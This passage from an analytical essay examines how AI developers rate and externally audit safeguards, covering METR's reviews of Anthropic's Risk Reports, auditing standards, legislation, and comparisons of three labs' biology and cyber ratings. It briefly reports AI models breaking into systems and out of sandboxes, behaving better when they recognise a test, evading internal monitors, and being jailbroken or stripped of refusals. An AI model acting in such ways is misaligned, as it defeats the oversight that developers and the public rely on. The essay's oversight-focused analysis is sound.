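| What would reverse it | A universal jailbreak found in under 100 hours or open for more than seven days; a route without classifiers; testers reaching the weights; a more capable version. Expires on 1 March 2027 | Red-teaming, route checks and a theft test on Heron's own systems that meet the required level |

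The sheet combines the different kinds of verdict: a yes-or-no decision, confidence figures in place of a word such as "low", and the assumptions in the last row. The figures are still judgements, but outsiders can check them over time. If a company made 20 forecasts at 85% confidence, about three should turn out wrong, so if eight did, readers would know to discount its confidence.

The test was a single failed attempt, which rules out very little, so the 60% theft figure comes almost entirely from experts' opinion of the design. A reader who distrusts the design review has little reason to rely on the figure, and the sheet includes enough information to make that decision.

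The attacker and the required level are the same in both columns. A company with no evidence will be tempted to change them, for example by excluding criminals with $1 million because it hasn't tested against them. The sheet might then show a pass, but for an easier standard.

"Not shown to be adequate" also differs from "inadequate". The company might test Heron's safeguards and find that they are excellent, in which case only the test results were missing and nothing needs repair. Developers already reason this way about capabilities when they apply stronger safeguards because they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The right-hand column applies the same caution to the safeguards.

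The most misleading entry would be "none known" in the row for gaps, because a company could truthfully write it whether it had checked every route yesterday or had never checked any. The company should therefore record when it last checked each route and treat a missing date as a gap.

A shortfall in deployment safeguards can justify delaying a release, but withholding Heron from the public would do little good if only the evidence about theft were missing. A thief could take the weights from the company's servers whether or not customers were using the model. The company would have to reduce the number of copies, cut staff access, move the weights somewhere better protected or stop training a more capable successor until it had tested its defences.

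## Having the rating checked from outside

Heron's developer wrote the entire rating sheet, so a reader who distrusts the company has little reason to trust the sheet. An outside review can help, but "review" may mean checking that the company followed its own procedure, checking that particular controls exist and work, or judging whether the company's conclusion is right.

### Three jobs with one name

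| | Procedure check | Control check | Conclusion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company do what it promised in its policy? | Does the safeguard exist, and did it work throughout the period? | Is the remaining risk as low as the company claims, and is that low enough? |
| Example at Anthropic | Did a Risk Report come out within six months of the last one? | Did the classifiers run on contractors' traffic? | Is the risk from known biological weapons "low"? |
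| Access | Policies, minutes and dated records | Live systems, logs and the staff who run them | All of these, plus unpublished test results and the reasoning behind the verdict |
| Skill | Ordinary auditing | Security engineering and red-teaming | Knowledge of weapons, attackers and model testing |
| Independence | No financial stake in the company | Also no part in building the control | Also enough money and standing to publish an unwelcome answer |
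| Agreed standard | The company's policy | A written specification of the control | None |

A company can pass a procedure check while its safeguards are failing. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report on schedule, and a procedure check would have found it complete, even though the classifiers had been off for contractors for nine months. A control check on contractor access would have found the gap. But a control check can't show that classifiers are enough protection for a given model, even when they run well.

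Most readers want the conclusion itself checked, but there are no agreed criteria for that check. Accountants will give a formal opinion on a claim only if there are "suitable criteria" for judging it, meaning a standard that would lead different competent people to much the same answer from the same facts. Accounting rules provide such a standard for company accounts. There is no agreement on what probability "very low risk of catastrophe" means, how much testing is enough to support that claim, or how to treat a danger that other companies' models already pose. Technical expertise also can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

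Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same evidence and disagree without either having made a mistake, which is why independence matters most for the conclusion check. Another engineer can check the logs to verify a report that a classifier was off, but when an expert reports that the risk seems low, readers mostly have to decide whether they trust the expert.

### When Anthropic must ask for a review

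Under its policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer does not assess whether the safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic must obtain a "full external review", which checks a Risk Report's conclusions, only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one past the threshold for automated AI research. A significantly redacted report omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each judge a report to be significantly redacted. Anthropic itself determines whether a model is highly capable.

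Anthropic would therefore not have to ask for a review of a model that could give serious help to people making biological weapons, even if it redacted most of its evidence, unless the model had also passed the research threshold. When a review is compulsory, Anthropic must share every section with at least one reviewer, including those on weapons and security, and may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

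The threshold may already matter. METR found in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not write that study, as thinking that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" part of the threshold. If Anthropic agreed, its next heavily redacted report would need a full review. McCandlish's promised analysis of where the company stands against its policy will therefore also affect whether outsiders get to check the rest of its ratings. Anthropic still has an incentive to stop just short of the threshold, though a review would burden it far less than a pause would have.

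The trust can also request a review of any report, or part of one, at any time. The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so.

Anthropic requires reviewers to know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, for example when a model behaves better because it recognises a test. The reviewers, their superiors and their organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither the reviewers nor their superiors may be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams that depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income and reputation. The trust has to approve the choice of reviewers.

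The timing is weaker, because the review comes too late to affect the decision it examines. Reviewers get the report within a week of the Board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report and the plans that depend on it. The review can still embarrass them or change the next report. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the Board sees the report, and may require this later.

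Reviewers have to address whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They also judge the redactions, including whether any bear on their disagreements. They may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment, because there are no established organisations or procedures for it.

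### METR's reviews, October 2025 to May 2026

METR has done most of the reviews so far, and Anthropic has sought them voluntarily. Bowman and colleagues wrote their 2025 pilot report on sabotage as practice for duties that Anthropic's policy might later impose, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was practice for the reviewers as well. For that review, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, answered its questions in writing and let it interview staff.

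In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw text that Anthropic had left out of the public version. It also used its own measurements of the model, including how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete, and early results from tests it had not released, so it depended less on what Anthropic chose to share.

The report also changed while METR was reviewing it. METR published reviews of both the version dated 11 February and the one it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version, and promised a new review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Without that precaution, a company could publish a favourable review next to a report that the reviewer had never seen.

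The review of 8 May 2026 was the most critical. It covered the part of the February Risk Report on automated research, in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". Its argument focused on full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced the researchers.

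METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but it also had evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic had none of this later evidence when it decided to release the model, so the review supports Anthropic's conclusion but not how the company reached it.

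METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response to its review, and published a second review that anticipated the changes. But it recommended that readers use the original review, which assessed what Anthropic had first put forward. Even in the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not find that the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR also recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

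### More access and more redactions

METR reviewed two sections of the August Risk Report on quite different terms. Its staff have since begun working inside the company under a third arrangement.

| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | The internal version of the Risk Report and nothing else | Could veto publication or redact any part |
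| Automated research section, 5 November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | No veto. Can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. But a veto can influence reviewers who know it exists, even if the company never uses it, so METR is right to state the terms at the top of each review.

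METR had far more evidence for the November review. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary of the accompanying study, dates the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw measurements from several stages of training, test scores for internal models, forecasts for future models and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. It also interviewed staff. METR acknowledges that the evidence allowed several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's redactions make the public rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

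A reviewer who sees more will reach a better-informed opinion, but more of the evidence for it will be secret. With the lightweight review, readers can at least compare the comments with the published report. They learn more from the deeper review if METR is right, but are less likely to notice if it is wrong. METR reduces this problem by negotiating the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

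The embedded team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague, and that the company may share details of a model's design after internal approval if the stakes justify it. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

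Outside review can also expose problems before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic's July search of its test transcripts found the three break-ins by its models but missed some transcripts. Its staff noticed the omission in August only because they were collecting material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the missed transcripts contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is a good reason to give reviewers raw records instead of a finished report, since the company has to find and count the records first.

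### How independent METR is

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

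Security professionals disagreed about the arrangement. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the firm Suzu Labs, who expects the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave important material unread. He would treat their findings as the results of a pilot. John Strand, who owns a security testing company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

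Gyges's point about authority is well founded, since METR cannot stop a release or demand a document, and Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on. But METR's right to publish without a veto gives it some influence. If Anthropic shut METR out after an unwelcome finding, METR could say so, which would damage Anthropic's reputation.

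A reviewer's friendly ties to the companies it reviews are more of a concern than its funding. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, reports about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so METR can more easily withstand losing a company's goodwill. The same list records two security incidents at METR that year. Attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer's secrets might be stolen from a reviewer who has access like an employee's, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit that access.

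### What nobody has reviewed

METR's list, which runs to 5 November 2026, has no reviews of weight security or safeguards against misuse. Its reviews of Anthropic's reports concern models that might act against their developer's wishes, or AI that speeds up research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was also about misalignment, in AI agents that the companies use internally.

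METR has done some control checks too. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These checks concern the behaviour of the companies' own agents, so they don't show whether a customer could misuse a model or a criminal could steal it.

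The August Risk Report includes a passage on weight security in its misalignment section, among the measures that could block a model's harmful actions. Jurkovic and colleagues had access to that section, so they may well have read the passage. But they were reviewing the risk from a misaligned model, which is different from the risk that a gang bribes an engineer to steal the weights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, comes closest to reviewing the safeguards against misuse. NDTV reports that it published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The matching chapter of the February report included a section on how often highly effective universal jailbreaks were available and how quickly staff fixed them. A reviewer of such a chapter has to consider the classifiers as well as the biology, and would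 need skills in attacking AI systems that a pathogen specialist may not have.

SecureBio has weaker rights than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public |
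| Third, METR | Like an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

The only outside review that covers misuse of Anthropic's models is also the only one that Anthropic can keep from being published. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger rights after the current review. Until then, a favourable review from the first tier deserves less weight than an equally favourable one from METR.

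The consulting firm Accenture is also working with Anthropic, through its AI business, Faculty. According to NDTV, the planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. The adversarial testing could cover classifiers, which would make it a control check. A large consulting firm has the staff for such work and is unlikely to depend on one client, but a firm that also sells AI services may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among the things an evaluator needs.

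No review of Anthropic's conclusion about its weight security has been published, so readers have only general certificates and the company's statement that it uses penetration testers.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun to write outside checks into law, though most of the rules stop short of the adequacy judgement.

| Rule | Date | Outside check | Does it reach the adequacy judgement? |
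|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; the European Commission could enforce the duties behind it from August 2026 | Qualified independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Partly. They supply evidence, and the company decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards | No. It requires disclosure and no review |
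| California's SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Approved private bodies would certify developers that choose to take part | Potentially, because the certifier would have to decide what was enough |
| California's AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | AI auditors would enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct | No. It concerns who may audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same disclosure as in California | No |
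| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Independent audit | Only as far as the standard that the auditor has to apply |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators | Not necessarily, and the accord is voluntary |

The EU code goes further than the other rules now in force. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or unless they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. If they found nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They also send any reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers to the EU's AI Office, where an official could compare several companies' evidence on weight security.

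A developer that uses little or no outside review can comply with SB 53 by describing that approach. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois has now adopted such a requirement with an earlier start date.

The value of an audit depends on the standard the auditor uses. Under California's abandoned clause, auditors would have checked whether a developer complied with its own safety protocol, which is a procedure check with some control checks added. Such an audit would catch a company that promised classifiers on every route and left one uncovered, but it wouldn't reveal whether the company had promised enough. It would also give developers a reason to promise less.

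The choice of document the auditor checks against also matters. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company addresses its legal duties in separate compliance documents. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the compliance framework as weaker than the policy, with no binding provisions at all on models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic could receive an entirely favourable audit against that framework while missing its own more demanding recommendations on theft. Anthropic has also shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Such a law might affect the Illinois audits before they begin.

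SB 813 would come closest to an outside check of a developer's conclusion, because a private body would have to approve the developer's precautions. Certification would help the developer in court if someone sued over harm from its model, which gives companies a reason to take part but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The state would therefore have to check the certifiers. AB 1405 would address part of that problem by regulating auditors' conduct, including conflicts of interest, but it would not set a standard for how much protection is enough.

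Under the White House pledge, as Anthropic describes it, a company can work with "auditors or evaluators", so it could keep its promise by having them test a model's abilities and not its safeguards.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors give one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is standard in a normal annual audit, the auditor does enough work to reduce the chance of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive conclusion, such as that the accounts are correct "in all material respects". This assurance is high but not a guarantee. For limited assurance, which many companies get for their half-year accounts, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for odd figures. The auditor then states a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

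The two kinds of wording are easy to confuse, and a company will naturally quote whichever sounds better. A reviewer may write "We found no problems" after a year of tests or an afternoon of interviews. METR's reviews are expert opinions and don't fit either form. They can be more useful than an audit, but METR has no agreed standard against which to declare a Risk Report correct in all material respects.

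Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The levels mostly describe how deeply an auditor looks and how much the auditor has to take on trust, whereas limited and reasonable assurance describe how strong a conclusion the work supports.

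A reader needs to know both how much access the auditor had and how much assurance the auditor gives. An auditor with deep access to the company might still give only limited assurance about weight security, because no practical number of simulated thefts would support more. An auditor with narrow access could give reasonable assurance about one classifier if the company's records were complete. As with RAND's levels, a number alone would leave out what the auditor examined.

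### An opinion an auditor could sign today

Heron's developer had classifiers on five access routes and sent a forbidden request through each route every day from September to November. An independent auditor could give the following opinion on that safeguard. The opinion assumes the facts on the rating sheet and that the company began keeping complete request counts on 1 November.

> The company states that its biological classifier examined every request to Heron on all five access routes from 1 September to 30 November 2026. Our standard was that, on each route and each day, the classifier recorded a result for every request the servers answered, and the system blocked the forbidden request that staff sent as a test. We identified the routes from the servers' records, not from the company's list. For November, we compared the servers' count of requests with the classifier's count for each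 route and day, and sent our own forbidden requests at times the company did not know. Complete counts do not exist for September and October, so for those months we examined the results of the company's daily tests and interviewed the staff responsible. In our opinion, with reasonable assurance, the company's statement is correct in all material respects for November. For September and October we give limited assurance. The classifier did not run for outside testers on 14 and 15 October, when that route carried 310 requests. Apart from this, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the statement is incorrect for those two months. We give no opinion on how hard the classifier is to defeat, whether the company's safeguards are adequate, or the risk that Heron poses.

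The opinion rests entirely on things an auditor can count, and ordinary technology auditors already know how to do the work. They would need access to server records, permission to send test requests and someone to write those requests, but they wouldn't need to know how to build a weapon. The company could publish the full opinion because it doesn't help an attacker.

The wording for September and October is weaker because daily tests can establish only so much. Even if the tests fell at random moments, a route that passed all 61 could, at 95% confidence, have had its classifier off nearly 5% of the time. The comparison of counts in November covers every request, so a gap would be much harder to miss.

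The auditor should report every period without a classifier, however few requests it affected, because attackers may concentrate on a gap that carries little ordinary traffic. A common rule of thumb in financial audits is to ignore errors below about 5% of profit, but a similar cutoff would be wrong here.

Auditors could give similar opinions on other lines of the sheet, such as how quickly staff fixed the October jailbreak, how many employees can reach the weights, or whether the limit on outgoing data stayed at its stated rate. They could also confirm that the theft test took place, who carried it out and what access the testers had. But they could not sign off on the developer's 60% estimate that a criminal group's next operation would fail, because security experts have no agreed method for turning one failed attack and a design review into a probability.

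## Comparing ratings between companies

A reader could not use an auditor's opinion on Heron's classifiers to judge whether Heron is safer than a rival's model, because the rival may use the same words to mean something else in its own rating.

### Five fields behind a rating

Suppose two companies each rate their risk of biological misuse "low". The first assumes an attacker with an undergraduate degree and $30,000. It tested only its public app, in January, and counted only the risk its model adds beyond that of competitors' models. The second assumes a well-funded team of specialists, tested every access route last month, and counted all the risk from its model. If the first company used the second's approach, it might have to rate its risk high.

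A reader can compare such ratings by listing five things for each one: the capability threshold, the assumed attacker, the access routes covered, the date of the evidence, and whether the company judged the risk in absolute terms or relative to other models.

A company can also compare a new model with one of its own. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low risk of misaligned behaviour. This saves work, but any mistake in the old assessment carries over to the new one. Three weeks later, in its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from very low to low.

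The reader then marks any field that a company has not disclosed and compares only the fields that both companies fill. If a company names no attacker, guessing that it has the usual one in mind could decide the result of the comparison. "Undisclosed" is also a strong claim, so a reader should search the company's full documents before making it and leave the field blank until then.

Readers can sometimes rank two companies' ratings even when the companies fill in the same field differently. If the other fields match, a company that claims low risk against a stronger attacker and on more routes has made the stronger claim. But if one company assumes a stronger attacker and the other covers more routes, neither claim implies the other, so the ratings can't be ranked.

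### Three flagship models

The tables below apply this procedure to Anthropic's Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, but Mythos 5 is the most capable public model in the company's latest Risk Report.

The entries come from the companies' safety frameworks, their stated verdicts and news coverage. Most readers won't go beyond these sources, since the full reports can be long (Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon has 217 pages). "Blank" means that these sources don't provide the information. The full system cards may fill some of the blanks, so a blank is not evidence that a company is hiding something.

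| Biology | Anthropic: Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Low but not negligible risk, with safeguards | Blank | May be approaching the first critical level without safeguards; safe to use with them |
| Threshold | Significant help with known weapons | High: meaningful help with known threats | Level 1: help that adds severe expected harm |
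| Attacker | People with basic technical training | Novices with a basic relevant background | People with low to medium resources |
| Access routes | The whole company, including contractor platforms | Blank | Blank |
| Evidence no later than | 15 July 2026 | Blank | October 2026 |
| Absolute or relative | Both | Remaining risk, weighed against what rivals' models already pose | Blank |

| Cybersecurity | Anthropic: Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind: Gemini 4 Argon |
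|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Test results, but no risk rating | Critical, with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | The same as for biology |
| Threshold | Blank | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Level 1: significant help with high-impact attacks |
| Attacker | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Access routes | Selected organisations; the general version, Fable 5, blocks high-risk tasks | Standard release refuses advanced tasks; approved users can do them | Standard release has guardrails; trusted defenders and Google's own teams work without them |
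| Evidence no later than | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Absolute or relative | Blank | Remaining risk, weighed against what rivals' models already pose | Blank |

Excluding the verdicts, ten of the table's 30 cells are empty, four in biology and six in cybersecurity. Only four of the ten rows have entries for all three companies: the threshold and attacker for biology, and the routes and date for cybersecurity.

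OpenAI's announcements about Astra focused on cybersecurity, so OpenAI's biology column contains only what its framework sets for any model at the High level. Anthropic's cyber column has little in it because the four risks Anthropic rated in February did not include cyberattacks, and the contents of its August report list no cyber threshold among the changes to its policy.

No company's cyber judgement specifies an attacker's skill or budget. Google's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, mentions only "threat actors pursuing high-impact cyberattacks". This is partly excusable because a model that can break into systems unaided makes its user's skill less important. But the user's resources still matter for the safeguards, because a state can spend months looking for a jailbreak, which a petty criminal probably can't do.

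The biology verdicts on Mythos 5 and Argon are hard to rank because they describe different things. Anthropic rated the risk left after Mythos 5's safeguards as "low", while Google DeepMind said it "cannot rule out" that Argon would have a dangerous ability without any safeguards. Both statements could be true of the same model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, also sets "tracked" capability levels alongside the critical ones for some risks, so readers have to check which kind of level a verdict refers to.

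The dates of ratings matter too, because Anthropic's biology rating covers the period to 15 July, when its filter was stricter than the one now running. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August. In November it released Fable 5.2, which blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). If Fable 5.1 blocked as much as Fable 5 did after the August change, Fable 5.2 blocks only about 9% of what Fable 5 blocked at launch. Anthropic says the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those in 5.1, and fewer false alarms would be an improvement.

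"Restricted access" to models for cybersecurity work can vary widely between companies. Google DeepMind promised Argon without cyber guardrails to trusted defenders and its own staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. It later opened the standard version to subscribers and developers and let more defenders into its trusted-access programme, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Anthropic vets organisations that want Mythos 5.2, but its Enterprise customers can use the model without passing that check through Claude Security, a code-scanning product. OpenAI began with a small group of testers. Comparing the risk would require knowing how many people each company has approved and what they can do through each product.

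A second pass through the full documents should start with Google DeepMind's 217-page report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which has separate sections on the coverage and the robustness of the safeguards, for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. The report may still leave some questions open, since Mowshowitz often could not tell what its scores meant. He also objects that Google switched its comparisons between two earlier Gemini models so that Argon always came out ahead.

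### Scorecards based on documents

Several organisations compare AI developers, most of them relying mainly on what the companies write. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what twelve published policies have in common and does not rank the companies. METR last updated it in December 2025, and since then Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of its policy and Google DeepMind has replaced version 3.0. A reader can use the survey to help fill in the threshold and attacker fields, but not to check whether a company followed its policy.

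In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' risk management, giving Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It rated none of them better than "weak". Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. They found that a company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score only 52%, about three times the median.

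These percentages measure commitments, so a company with good defences and a vague policy would score badly, and a company could raise its score by rewriting its policy without changing any controls. The documents still matter because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents, benchmark results, and a survey that five of the companies answered.

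| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but it was 0.02 points short of the 2.3 needed to keep that grade. The three leaders also have the same grade for risk assessment, the part of the index that covers capability tests, outside testing and bug bounties.

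Few of the 37 indicators measure how well a safeguard works. Four are sets of safety benchmarks, which count towards the grade for current harms along with matters such as user privacy and military use. None is specifically about the security of model weights. The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator counted, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't work out exactly why one company got a higher grade than another.

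The index's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same headings as SaferAI's four dimensions, so the two scorecards are probably not independent. Yet Anthropic got a B- from one and "weak" from the other, partly because the scales differ and perhaps partly because Anthropic had rewritten its policy in between. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the index's finding that the largest companies had weakened their commitments, which is important but, like the ratings, is about documents.

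### Tests across several companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well safeguards perform. It found a 40-fold increase in the expert effort needed for a jailbreak, which is the best-known comparison of two systems' safeguards. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives this headline result without naming either model, so a customer choosing between two companies can't use it. FAR.AI's leaderboard is more useful for that because it put a price on jailbreaking named models.

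AISI also needs access to the models, and it can't rank them fairly if it gets one company's before release and another's months later or never. Amar Ujala, a Hindi-language newspaper, reports that AISI was testing Argon in the autumn, but that the US government had asked for new models to be kept from AISI until American tests were finished. It also reports that Anthropic had refused to give Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States. By November some foreign companies had that model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and AISI tested the model behind version 5.2 before its release.

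METR came closest to equal access in its *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot study of misaligned agents at four developers. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and see the model's raw reasoning. Each also shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report that did not need the companies' approval.

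METR did not rank the companies and says it tried not to invite comparisons between them. It also let any company leave without public notice until that company had approved the use of its private information. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors. But readers would not know if a fifth had joined and left after poor results, so they can't treat the published group as a complete sample. To protect its working relationships, METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

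Giving one team equal access to every company would work better for comparing misuse safeguards than for comparing weight security. The team could send the same requests to every company's model in the same month and publish each company's results by name. Companies are much less likely to let one team attack all their data centres.

### Models with public weights

Some developers, including DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, publish the weights of some of their models. Weight security doesn't apply to these models because anyone can download them. Scorers can distort a comparison if they mark weight security "not applicable" and average the other fields, because a company that publishes its weights may then score better than one that protects them imperfectly.

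Most deployment safeguards also disappear, as they would on a stolen copy. Trained refusals come with the weights, but a user can remove them by training the model further, and can then share the altered version.

Even the refusals that come with a model may be weak. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards in 98–100% of attempts in every field tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Stronger safeguards would help people who use the model through DeepSeek's own service, but would matter much less for downloaded copies.

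The developer of such a model therefore has to show that the model is safe without safeguards. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its 2025 model with public weights, it trained versions to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks and concluded that even these did not reach its High threshold. METR reviewed the method and made recommendations. This is the right kind of evidence, but the conclusion has to stay true after release. A company can repair a faulty classifier, but it can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied, and the tools those people use to improve the model will get better.

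For a model with published weights, the entry for access routes is "everyone, permanently". The last of the five fields also needs care, because developers often defend publishing weights by pointing to similar models that are already available. If ten developers in turn each release a model that makes catastrophe 5% more likely than the previous one did, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 63%.

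A fair comparison is between the danger of the public model without safeguards and the residual risk of the closed model, including the chance that someone steals it. The closed model may pose less risk even if it is more capable, but it loses much of that advantage if its weights are poorly protected.

### Three possible common measures

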